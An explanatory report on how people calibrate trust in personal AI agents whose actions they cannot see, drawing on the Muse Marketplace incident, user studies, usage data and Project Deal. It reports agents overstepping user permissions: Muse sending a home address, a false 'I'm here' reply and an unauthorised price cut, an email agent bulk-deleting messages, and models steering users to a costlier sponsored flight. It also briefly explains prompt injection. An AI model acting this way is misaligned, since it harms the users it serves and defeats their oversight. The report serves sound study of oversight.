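# How people decide whether to trust AI agents whose actions they cannot see

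## Handing tasks to an agent whose actions are not seen

A personal AI agent is a software system that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks for one particular person. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses the steps, and other software executes them: it opens web pages, fills in forms, sends messages and pays. People give these agents errands such as booking travel, clearing an inbox or selling a used car. The products reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) named as an open question how much access ordinary consumers would grant it. OpenAI followed with a line of agents under the name Dots. By then Muse had more than five million downloads, according to Sensor Tower data in Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run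 your life. Should you let them?*

A person who gives an agent a task usually sees the result, or a short message about it, and little of what the agent did. So they have to base their trust on something other than watching it work, and that trust may not match how the agent behaves.

### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, put Meta's AI agent, Muse, in charge of selling his things on Facebook Marketplace, including a Logitech keyboard for CA$15. Within a day, a buyer he did not know turned up outside his home at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the man's offer, agreed a pickup and given out Robb's home address. The Associated Press reported the incident in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

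NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* sets out a fairly exact timeline from Robb's screenshots. The buyer wrote that he would come between 8 and 10 pm. He reached the building at about 9:15, sent several messages and waited. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38, upset, and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb learned of this when Muse wrote to him that night and said it had already apologized to the buyer from his account. The headline of TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* comes from the aftermath, when Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup and Muse promised to do so.

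| Stage | What Robb could see | What he did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | His listing, his instructions, a request for permission | How far the permission reached |
| Bargaining | The chat in his own account, had he opened it | Muse accepting the offer and sending the address |
| Pickup | Nothing, until Muse wrote to him | The buyer waiting; the false "I'm here" reply |
| Afterwards | Muse's message, the chat, the negative rating | Why Muse had treated the pickup as approved |

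Robb had the most trouble finding out why Muse had shared his address. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* pointed out that the screenshots didn't establish the cause, and that doing so would take a log or an explanation from Meta. An explanation came after Robb's posts went viral and a Meta executive, David Singleton, got involved. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* gives Robb's revised account, in which Muse had created a reply template that included the pickup address. He said he had chosen "allow always" rather than "allow one time", and Muse then sent the message to everyone who made an offer. KSL's version of the Associated Press story also says the address was in a template for replies to buyers. Robb had thought that Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever he had clicked.

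With a second item, Muse apparently indicated to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was the agent's error. Muse had acted within a permission that Robb misunderstood when it handled the address, but here it departed from his instruction. Clearer permissions would help with the first problem, but only a more reliable agent would help with the second. To the seller, both look much the same at first, as a deal he did not want. A seller without Robb's audience would probably have had to guess which had happened.

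### How an agent works out of view

*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how most current agents work. The language model receives the user's request together with context, such as standing instructions, profile data, memory and material from third parties. Its output may include reasoning, a reply to the user, and calls to external tools. Tool calls carry out actions such as running a search, querying a database or sending an email. The agent runs in a loop, and the model uses the result of each step to choose the next.

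In a Marketplace sale, the loop might start when a buyer sends a message. The software passes it to the model along with the listing, the seller's instructions and the reply template. The model writes an answer, a tool sends it from the seller's account, and the agent waits for the next message. This can all happen while the seller is away. He is involved only when a permission rule requires the agent to stop and ask him a question.

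Muse has such rules. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes a second agent, Sentinel, which runs apart from Muse on the same machine. Sentinel has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the person for permission when needed. Meta says Muse also checks with the person before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase." With each request, the user learns that an action is about to happen and can refuse it. Robb gave up both the notice and the power to refuse when he chose "allow always," and the loss of notice is easy to overlook. Mint draws a related distinction between permission for a task and approval of each action within it, since a person who lets an agent run a conversation has not thereby agreed to every decision the agent makes in it.

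Even without a standing permission, users would miss much of what an agent does. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's data centres and keeps working after the user closes the app. Some products let the user watch the agent's browser, but the Hindustan Times reporter, who tried three agents, was uneasy to find that one called Instinct had no live view. Agents' speed also makes them hard to follow. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history in under a second. When agents deal with each other, as Stewart Gloster and colleagues expect them to in commerce, they do so faster and in greater numbers than people can oversee.

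A large volume of material can make a safeguard fail, as well as overwhelm an observer. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, let an agent manage her email and told it to "confirm before acting." Stewart Gloster and colleagues report that the inbox was so large that the agent failed to attend to this instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. A rule that separate software enforces does not depend on the model's attention as her instruction did, though Robb's case shows that the user can switch such a rule off without understanding what he has done.

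Users and companies can also disagree about what the user permitted. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, found that Muse's Mac app had synced his text messages, although he believed he had explicitly denied it access. Singleton answered that message syncing is opt-in, which implied that Aten had turned it on. Aten remains certain that he did not, and says that the design is at fault anyway if people can turn on syncing without knowing it.

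Some of this obscurity comes with delegation. A seller who read every message before his agent sent it would know exactly what the agent was doing, but he would save little work beyond the typing. Short reports spare him that reading by leaving out some of what the agent did.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for this problem predates language models. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on why people depend on automatic systems too much or too little, with examples from aircraft, ships and paper mills. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve that person's goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability." Vulnerability matters because someone with nothing to lose if the agent fails has no need to trust it.

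Reliance is behaviour, such as delegating a task, granting access or skipping a check. In 1995 the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party, which is closer to behaviour than Lee and See's definition. Lee and See separate trust, an attitude, from reliance because behaviour has other causes. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. People may also rely on a system for reasons other than trust. Robb said he went into the sale "like a guinea pig", as a reviewer curious about a new product, so the wide access he gave Muse is weak evidence of how much he trusted it.

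An agent's trustworthiness is how reliable, competent and loyal it actually is at a given task, whatever anyone believes. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do, which leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They call too little trust "distrust", which leads people to leave a capable system unused. Some paper-mill operators, for instance, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

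Two further properties of trust, resolution and specificity, matter for agents that do many kinds of work. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Trust has high functional specificity when it follows the capability of each of a system's functions, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes from one situation to the next. A seller might reasonably trust an agent to answer questions about a keyboard's condition, trust it less to bargain, and not trust it at all to decide who learns where he lives. The question "Do you trust Muse?" therefore has no single good answer, and trust has to be calibrated for each task and over time.

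Overreliance, finally, means accepting or delegating work that the agent does wrongly. Unlike overtrust, which is an attitude, overreliance is conduct, and a person can show one without the other. Someone who correctly believes that an agent fails once in twenty errands, and delegates anyway because the errands are trivial, will sometimes accept bad work without having misjudged anything. A single bad outcome, even one as alarming as Robb's, therefore cannot establish that the user's trust was miscalibrated. Robb's belief that Muse would ask him first, however, is evidence that his trust was miscalibrated.

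### Performance, process and purpose

That belief concerned how the agent operates, which falls under one of Lee and See's three bases of trust. These bases classify the information that trust can rest on, and Lee and See take them from earlier work by Lee and Moray.

*Performance* is what the automation does, now and in the past, including its reliability, predictability and ability to achieve the user's goals. Robb had little evidence of it, because Muse had been on the market for only a few weeks and this was an experiment. Good performance elsewhere, such as choosing a good restaurant, would have been weak evidence of how well Muse could bargain with strangers, because performance is specific to the task and the situation. The sale then provided some evidence: a missed pickup, a negative rating and, on the other item, a wrong price.

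*Process* is how the automation operates and whether that suits the situation. Robb thought the process included a final check with him, but his own setting had removed that step. His expectation was understandable, since Meta had told the public that Muse checks before sensitive actions, and most people would count sending their home address to a stranger as one. Mint infers from the screenshots that Muse treated the pickup as part of the task. If so, Robb and Muse differed on what counted as a sensitive action, and he found this out only when the buyer came.

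*Purpose* is why the developers built the automation and whether the person is using it as they intended. In trust between people, the corresponding basis is benevolence, which includes whether the other party has a motive to lie. Nothing in the reports suggests that Muse served anyone but Robb, and its mistake seems to have come from pushing too hard to close the sale. Still, he could not have verified this from what he saw, because Meta runs both the agent and the marketplace, and a completed sale looks the same whichever interest it served. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that users may find it hard to know whether an agent is working for them or for a retailer. Her example was Walmart's shopping agent, Sparky, whose users fill baskets almost 40% larger than those of people who browse normally.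 The figure is suggestive at most, because people who already intend to buy more may be the ones who use the agent, and Sparky is openly a retailer's tool. An agent can also start serving someone else's interests partway through a task. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent mistakes them for its user's.

People infer one basis for trust from another. They watch a system's performance and infer its process, or they learn the designer's intent and infer how the system must work. Robb may have done the latter, since an agent meant to help one person would presumably ask that person before telling a stranger where he lives. Lee and See argue that sound inferences of this kind help make trust appropriate, and that trust resting on a single basis tends to be fragile. They add that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes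 impractical," which is when these inferences matter.

### Hidden action

Economists have studied the same condition among people for half a century. In principal-agent theory the principal is the one who delegates (an employer, an insurer, a client) and the agent is the one who acts. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the standard model. The agent privately takes an action *a*. Chance supplies a random state of the world, θ. Together they determine the outcome:

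x = x(a, θ)

The principal sees the outcome x, but not the agent's action *a* or the luck θ. A good or bad outcome may therefore come from the agent's conduct or from luck. The usual name for *a*, used in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is a "hidden action".

Holmstrom illustrates the model with a machine repairman. The repairman's effort determines how long, on average, the machine will run before it breaks down again, but chance also affects when each breakdown happens. The owner sees only how long the machine ran, and can tie pay to that time. In Holmstrom's numerical example, the repairman dislikes effort equally whether or not the owner can observe his work directly, but he exerts an effort of 1 when the owner can and only ½ under the best contract based on running time.

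In the keyboard sale, x is the missed pickup and the negative rating. Muse's conduct contributed to this outcome, and so did chance, because Robb happened to be unavailable that evening. If he had been at home and content with the price, Muse would have done exactly the same things, including sending his address to everyone who made an offer, but Robb would have had about CA$15 and a favourable view of his agent.

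The analogy carries over to software only in its structure of information, in which one party acts and the other sees an outcome that conduct and luck have jointly produced. Holmstrom's agent dislikes effort and works for pay, and much of the theory concerns how to set that pay. Muse is not paid, and when it departs from what the user wants, the cause is a misunderstood permission, a mistake by the model, the developer's commercial interests or text planted by an attacker. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) warned against taking the word "effort" literally, since the model covers a wide range of services.

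One of Holmstrom's results also carries over, at least as a guide. In his model, any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both principal and agent better off. He was thinking of things like employee supervision and managerial accounting, where the evidence comes from the work and the agent does not simply write it. A principal who cannot watch the agent therefore has reason to look for other evidence of what it did, and to consider where that evidence comes from.

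Users of personal agents have several such signs. They can look at results, as Robb did when he saw the rating. Before any task begins, they can consider reputation, based on a company name like Meta or published scores. Other people recommend agents in posts and conversations, or just by downloading them in large numbers; Muse quickly became the most downloaded product in Apple's App Store. The interface also makes an impression through its permission requests, live views and, in Muse's case, a fuzzy egg-shaped mascot called Jolly. The agent gives a self-report, a message telling the user what it did, which is how Robb heard about the man outside his building. Meta also promises a "complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and plans to do.

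## What people delegate and how their trust changes with use

Robb assumed that Muse would check with him before it gave out his address. Some people who use or consider OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, make a similar assumption. OpenClaw connects a language model to a person's files, messaging accounts and operating-system commands. It spread beyond programmers in early 2026, and some people began charging to install it on other people's computers or remove it. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about such agents. One interviewee had imagined that "it would kind of stop and ask me a lot."

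### How people understand OpenClaw

Before the interviews, Peng and Li assembled a corpus on OpenClaw from official documentation, security advisories, research on malicious add-ons, news coverage, and tutorials and online discussions. They do not say how many items it holds. They relied on the documentation, advisories and firsthand technical reports for facts about the software, and on the news and tutorials for how people come across it. The corpus cannot show how common any problem is. They used it mainly to supply realistic cases for the interviews, such as installing an add-on written by a stranger.

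The interviewees were between 20 and 38 years old. Peng and Li looked for people with little technical knowledge, technical users who had configured AI tools, and experts who had deployed or inspected agents. Several had used OpenClaw or something similar, while others knew it only from tutorials, news or friends, so some answers are guesses about what the interviewee would do. Peng and Li give counts for only three of their nine findings, and these do not estimate proportions among users in general because the sample was small and chosen for variety.

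Fourteen of the 16 participants started using these agents because of urgency, pressure or social influence, without first weighing up security. One felt that "if I did not learn it now, I would be left behind." A few were just curious. Peng and Li count two for whom simple installation made it easier to start. Participants with less technical knowledge tended to see installation as an obstacle that a friend or a paid installer could deal with for them, although the agent gets much of its access during installation.

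Participants had the least understanding of "skills", OpenClaw's name for add-ons that give the agent new capabilities. Twelve of the 16 recognized a risk in the abstract but had no concrete idea of what a skill can do. They wondered whether it was a plugin, a script or just a better prompt. The difference matters because a script runs code on the user's machine, while a prompt only tells the agent what to do. A skill can also add other software and widen the agent's access.

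Participants also understood only some of the agent's privileges. They thought of documents and API keys (the credentials that let one program use another service), but often overlooked browser data, scheduled tasks and the settings files that control how a computer behaves. Many first described the agent as an advanced chatbot, then changed their minds when the interviewers asked about it installing packages or working through several steps without confirmation. Ordinary users aren't asked these questions, so they may keep thinking of the agent as a chatbot until something goes wrong.

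People, including technical users, were unsure whether deleting the application would also delete the files, credentials and background tasks it had left behind. Their doubt was reasonable, since an agent can change many parts of a computer outside its own folder. Participants also wanted to see afterwards what the agent had accessed and changed, and Peng and Li later built a prototype display for this.

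Because people knew so little about how the agent worked, they based their trust on cues such as popularity, a polished tutorial, a recommendation, or a source that looked "official". Few said they would regularly inspect a skill's code, and even the technically experienced did so selectively. Some would trust a knowledgeable friend's installation more than their own inspection, which is sensible if the friend has checked the code. Popularity and polish are weaker grounds for trust, because someone spreading a harmful skill can imitate them. Peng and Li cite a report by the security firm Koi Security, which counted 341 malicious OpenClaw skills.

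### Distrust and the intention to continue

People can have such doubts and still want to use the agent. For *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw, recruiting them through an online survey platform and communities interested in AI tools. More than half were under 30, 59% had a postgraduate degree, and 63% were students, academics or researchers. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

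Du's model assumes that beliefs about the agent shape feelings about it, and that these feelings shape the intention to use it. Du estimated these links together using structural equation modelling, a statistical method for testing a set of links like this. If the coefficients below are standardized, as is usual, each gives the change in one quantity, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in another, with the other predictors held constant.

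| What Du measured | Example of a statement | Mean | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | "Using OpenClaw enhances my overall productivity." | 3.85 | to attitude, 0.32 |
| Perceived intelligence | "OpenClaw appears intelligent when executing tasks." | 3.92 | to attitude, 0.27 |
| Personalization | "OpenClaw adjusts its services according to my preferences." | 3.78 | to attitude, 0.21 |
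| Perceived risk | "Using OpenClaw involves potential risks." | 3.18 | to distrust, 0.28 |
| Privacy concern | "I am concerned about how OpenClaw uses my personal data." | 3.21 | to distrust, 0.24 |
| Opacity | "The decision-making process of OpenClaw is unclear to me." | 3.34 | to distrust, 0.19 |
| Attitude | "Using OpenClaw is a good idea." | 3.87 | to intention, 0.49 |
| Distrust | "I feel sceptical about relying on OpenClaw." | 2.94 | to intention, −0.22 |

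In this model, opacity affects intention only through distrust. Multiplying the two coefficients (0.19 × −0.22) gives an indirect effect of about −0.04. The same calculation for relative advantage, the belief that OpenClaw is useful, gives 0.16, an effect nearly four times as strong. On average, respondents leaned towards calling OpenClaw opaque but still agreed (3.90) with statements such as "I intend to continue using OpenClaw in the future."

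Du's opacity statements measure whether respondents understand how OpenClaw arrives at its outputs. Du did not ask whether they know what the agent has done, so the results do not show that people hardly mind hidden action. A user may be baffled by how the agent reaches its outputs and yet have a complete record of every email it sent, or may have a fair idea of how language models work and not know what the agent did last night.

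The survey was also conducted only once, so it cannot establish the order assumed in the model. Someone who has already decided to keep OpenClaw may rate it as more intelligent for that reason. People who had given it up were probably less likely to answer. Du asked about people's intentions but did not observe whether the 436 respondents kept using OpenClaw, what they delegated to it or how closely they checked its work.

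The survey also can't show whether respondents' distrust was too high or too low, since that depends on how well OpenClaw works. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compares OpenClaw with Fo, an agent built by the paper's own authors. On the errands that both agents ran, OpenClaw completed 42% and Fo 71%. These results call for some caution because Fo's developers were testing a competitor. OpenClaw also failed some errands because it lacked a tool, such as a way to track an open task, and Du's respondents may have given it easier work. Still, a high score for perceived intelligence does not measure how often an agent completes its tasks.

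### What people hand over

Usage records show what people did rather than what they said they intended to do. The largest study of such records for a general-purpose agent is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025). It analysed desktop use of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, from 9 July to 22 October 2025. Every author except Yang, who is at Harvard, worked for Perplexity.

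The study counts a query as agentic if the agent takes control of the browser or acts in an outside application such as an email or calendar program. A web search alone does not qualify, since it fetches information without changing anything. After excluding business accounts, private browsing and the sample queries that Comet shows to new users, the study used software to classify the purpose of every agentic query from 100,000 randomly chosen users of the agent. The software identified the purpose correctly for 83% of queries in a test set of 1,000.

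Personal purposes accounted for 55% of agentic queries, professional ones for 30% and educational ones for 16% (figures are rounded). Shopping for goods was the most common personal use. Across all purposes, the ten most frequent tasks out of 90 made up 55% of queries, and most of them consisted of finding, reading or summarizing something. Help with course exercises came first at 9%, followed by summarizing research at 7%. Searching for products was in the top ten at 6%, but buying them and sending email were not. The tasks that most clearly changed something were editing documents or forms (7%) and managing account settings (4%).

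People therefore gave the agent control of their browser mostly for work in which a mistake does little harm or is easy to undo, although a wrong summary can mislead someone who never opens the original. Users may delegate less when more is at stake, or they may simply have had more reading to do than buying. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Yang and colleagues add that a query that looks like full delegation may not be, because a user may split up a job and delegate only part of it. They did not measure whether the agent did the work correctly or whether anyone checked.

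Comet's users were early adopters, and those who got access first used the agent most on average. In July, Comet opened to subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and selected people from a waiting list. This group made up 4.3% of users but 18.9% of agentic queries. People who could join only when Comet opened to everyone in October made up 67.4% of users and 32.7% of queries. Yang and colleagues calculate that an average July user made nine times as many agentic queries as an average October user. Part of that gap may be because the July group had 15 weeks to use the agent, while the October group had less than three.

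There are some signs that what people delegate changes with use. Productivity, learning and career tasks made up a larger share of people's agentic queries overall than of their first ones, while travel and media made up a smaller share. Yang and colleagues caution against reading much into so short a period, which also included the start of the university year and a promotion to students. The shift is also not clearly towards riskier tasks.

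Heavy use of Comet is also only weak evidence that people were content to leave the agent unsupervised. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of deployed agents, Comet proceeds on its own once started, whereas ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. Comet users who wanted a say in each step would have had to use a different product.

### Less approval, more interruption

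Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, does give users that choice. Until August 2026, it asked permission for each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by their number of past sessions. Those with fewer than 50 used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

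These figures compare groups of users who differ in more than experience. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Users the agent disappointed had presumably left long before that point. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from disappointed users leaving, and some, as Anthropic says, from people changing a default that never suited them.

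People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

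Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the same numbers and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

### Complacency or a better way of monitoring

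People who check an agent less often may be monitoring it better, because their attention is limited. A programmer who no longer has to approve dozens of harmless commands can spend the time on the few moments that matter. Experience also teaches people where the agent tends to go wrong, so they may catch as many mistakes with fewer checks. Anthropic's own use of Claude Code offers some support for this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the success ratings, which Claude made, are right, the agent became more reliable as staff relaxed their supervision.

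Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Switching the prompts off may be the next stage of the same complacency. The rise in interruptions could occur even if people were watching less. A user who objects to an action can refuse it at a permission prompt, but once the prompts are gone they have to interrupt the agent, so objections that used to be refusals now count as interruptions.

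Users can interrupt an agent more often while objecting less overall. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and refuse 3%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If each turn contained ten prompts and refusals fell at random, about a quarter of turns would include at least one refusal. Automatic approval would eliminate all of those refusals, and a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would replace only a small part of them. This is only an illustration, because real turns vary a great deal in length and refusals cluster.

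How much that loss matters depends on how good the refusals were. An approval rate of 97% would be appropriate if 97% of the requests were harmless, and most probably are. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the experiment was testing. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

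This is the most direct evidence here that attention wears off with repetition, though it covers one session, not months of use. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than people usually are. Anthropic also had a reason to publish an unflattering result for human review, since it was about to replace that review with auto mode, a feature in which a separate classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if the true share that people block is several times higher than 13.6%, newcomers who approve every step supervise the agent less closely than their settings suggest, and experienced users who stop doing so give up less oversight than it seems.

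Users reject plans more often than permission prompts. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, they reject it 39% of the time. A plan comes once, at the start, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt may be the fortieth of the day and consist of a line of code. The difference may partly reflect that plans are more often worth changing, but it suggests that people still exercise judgement when they can answer the question.

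To tell whether users become complacent or get better at monitoring with experience, researchers would need to know how many errors the agent makes and what share of them new and experienced users notice. Approval and interruption rates don't show this. If an agent made errors in 10% of turns, users who interrupted 9% of turns might be catching nearly all of the errors or hardly any, depending on which turns they interrupted. The same person could also be both complacent and better at monitoring, watching closely when the agent edits an important file and ignoring it the rest of the time.

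Findings about programmers may not apply to people who send an agent on errands. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, describes software as a domain where AI output is comparatively easy to verify, and Anthropic makes the same point about its own findings. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Programmers also get far more practice. A later Anthropic report puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, whereas someone who gave a personal agent one errand a day would need about two years to reach 750 errands. To interrupt an agent, a user has to be there while it works. A seller in Robb's position would have had to watch the chat and stop the agent before it sent the message with his address.

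Future figures on automatic approval will also be harder to interpret as trust. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except where people had fixed a different setting. New users can now work without permission prompts without having made any decision about the agent, whereas users previously had to choose to turn the prompts off.

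## What results reveal about an agent's conduct

A user who no longer sees permission prompts learns about an agent mostly from the results of its tasks. Some results are very informative. If an agent books a flight for the 14th when the user asked for the 4th, the confirmation shows the mistake within minutes. The user can recognize the mistake because they already knew the right date, and can attribute it to the agent because nobody else chose the date that was booked.

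The results of many errands are harder to judge. Chris Franco, an entrepreneur who has agents organize the receipts in his inbox, told CBS News that one took ten minutes to find a few subscriptions he wasn't using. This shows that the agent can find unused subscriptions, but not how many it missed, because any it overlooked would not appear in its spreadsheet. Franco could check by going through the receipts himself, but he estimates that this would take hours, which is why he delegated the job.

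Other harm appears late or falls on someone else. Robb saw his negative rating the same night, but everyone who made an offer on his keyboard may still have his address. If one of them misused it a year from now, he might never connect the two events. Disloyalty can also be hard to see. Suppose an agent picks the more expensive of two suitable hotels because its developer earns a commission. The user gets a good room and sees no reason to complain. They would notice the loss only if they knew what a competent and loyal agent would have booked.

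### Goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Patients and car owners have long had this problem. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) compares them with three more familiar types. Buyers already know the characteristics of ordinary goods, such as petrol. They can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before buying, and they learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them.

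A buyer may learn nothing from using a credence good. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones were faulty, so the driver cannot tell from the brakes whether the repair was necessary. A bad outcome can also mislead, since a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) explain that the expert knows more than the customer beforehand about what the customer needs, and often afterwards about what the customer got. As a result, customers who have paid for a repair still worry that the work was unnecessary or never done, as *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes.

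A personal agent is in a similar position to the mechanic, because it decides how much searching an errand requires, does the searching and presents the outcome. One errand can combine several types of good. A traveller can check a hotel's location on a map before paying and learn about the bed by sleeping in it, but whether the agent overlooked an equally good room for $30 less is a credence question. The traveller could answer it by repeating the search, though that would undo much of the benefit of delegating. The literature on credence goods is mostly about sellers who profit from cheating, but an agent may instead be bad at searching, and the traveller would find that no easier to detect.

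### Project Deal

An Anthropic experiment ran the same market several times with different agents, which provided a comparison that users usually lack. For *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without going back to the employees for approval.

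Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, represented everyone in Runs A and D. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only Run A was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people later met to exchange the goods. The participants did not know which run was real or how the runs differed until they had completed a survey.

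Opus did better than Haiku. Comparing the same people across the two mixed runs, Anthropic estimates that they completed 2.07 more deals with Opus. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, about 13% and 12% of the $20.05 average price across all runs. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The price estimates come only from completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

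| Outcome | Finding | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more with Opus | Unlikely (p = 0.001) |
| Price as seller | $2.68 higher with Opus | Unlikely (p = 0.030) |
| Price as buyer | $2.45 lower with Opus | Unlikely (p = 0.015) |
| Fairness of deals, 1 to 7 | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku | Practically no difference |
| Satisfaction with deals, 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher with Opus | Easily (p = 0.378) |
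| Ranking of the two mixed runs | 17 of 28 preferred their Opus run | Easily (p = 0.345) |

The participants' opinions hardly reflected these differences. On the fairness scale, 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 meant unfair to the other, so both averages were close to fair. The ranking came from the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred the goods and prices Haiku obtained. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

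Someone who sells a lamp for $18 may well be right to rate the deal as fair to both sides, even though a better agent would have got $20.68. To judge the agent, they would also need to know what other deals it could have made. The rankings are weaker evidence that people can't tell a better agent from a worse one. Only 28 people ranked their runs, and the 17 who preferred Opus are compatible with pure guessing, but also with a population in which more than three quarters would prefer their Opus run. People were also ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, so someone might reasonably have preferred Haiku's bundle because it included a book they wanted.

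The participants had more information than ordinary users. Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs before asking for their opinions, and they could watch two of the runs, including one of the mixed ones, on Slack while the agents bargained. A person with one agent and one result can't make that comparison and would probably find it harder to notice a weak agent. But the experiment may also have made people less attentive than usual. They were volunteers from the company that makes Claude, trading inexpensive things with colleagues and spending money the company had given them. Someone selling a car would have more reason to look up what similar cars sell for.

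Other research suggests that the gap between agents is not limited to Anthropic's models. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a 2025 study of agents negotiating in consumer markets, which found large differences in performance as well as overspending. There is less evidence that users don't notice such a gap.

Results can also mislead people about how their own instructions affected a deal. Anthropic found that agents told to bargain aggressively sold items for roughly $6 more, but almost all of the gap arose because the people who gave that instruction had asked for higher prices to begin with. After accounting for asking prices, it found no significant effect of aggressive instructions. A seller might well credit the instruction for the higher sale price anyway.

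Some mistakes were obvious at once. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, which he could recognize as a mistake without seeing another run of the market. He probably would not have noticed if the agent had paid a couple of dollars too much for a snowboard he wanted.

### Steering towards a sponsor's product

Haiku got worse deals because it was less capable. A capable agent can also get its user a worse deal if someone else has told it what to sell. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also cites a test of 23 models in which the company operating the assistant gently nudged it to recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models did.

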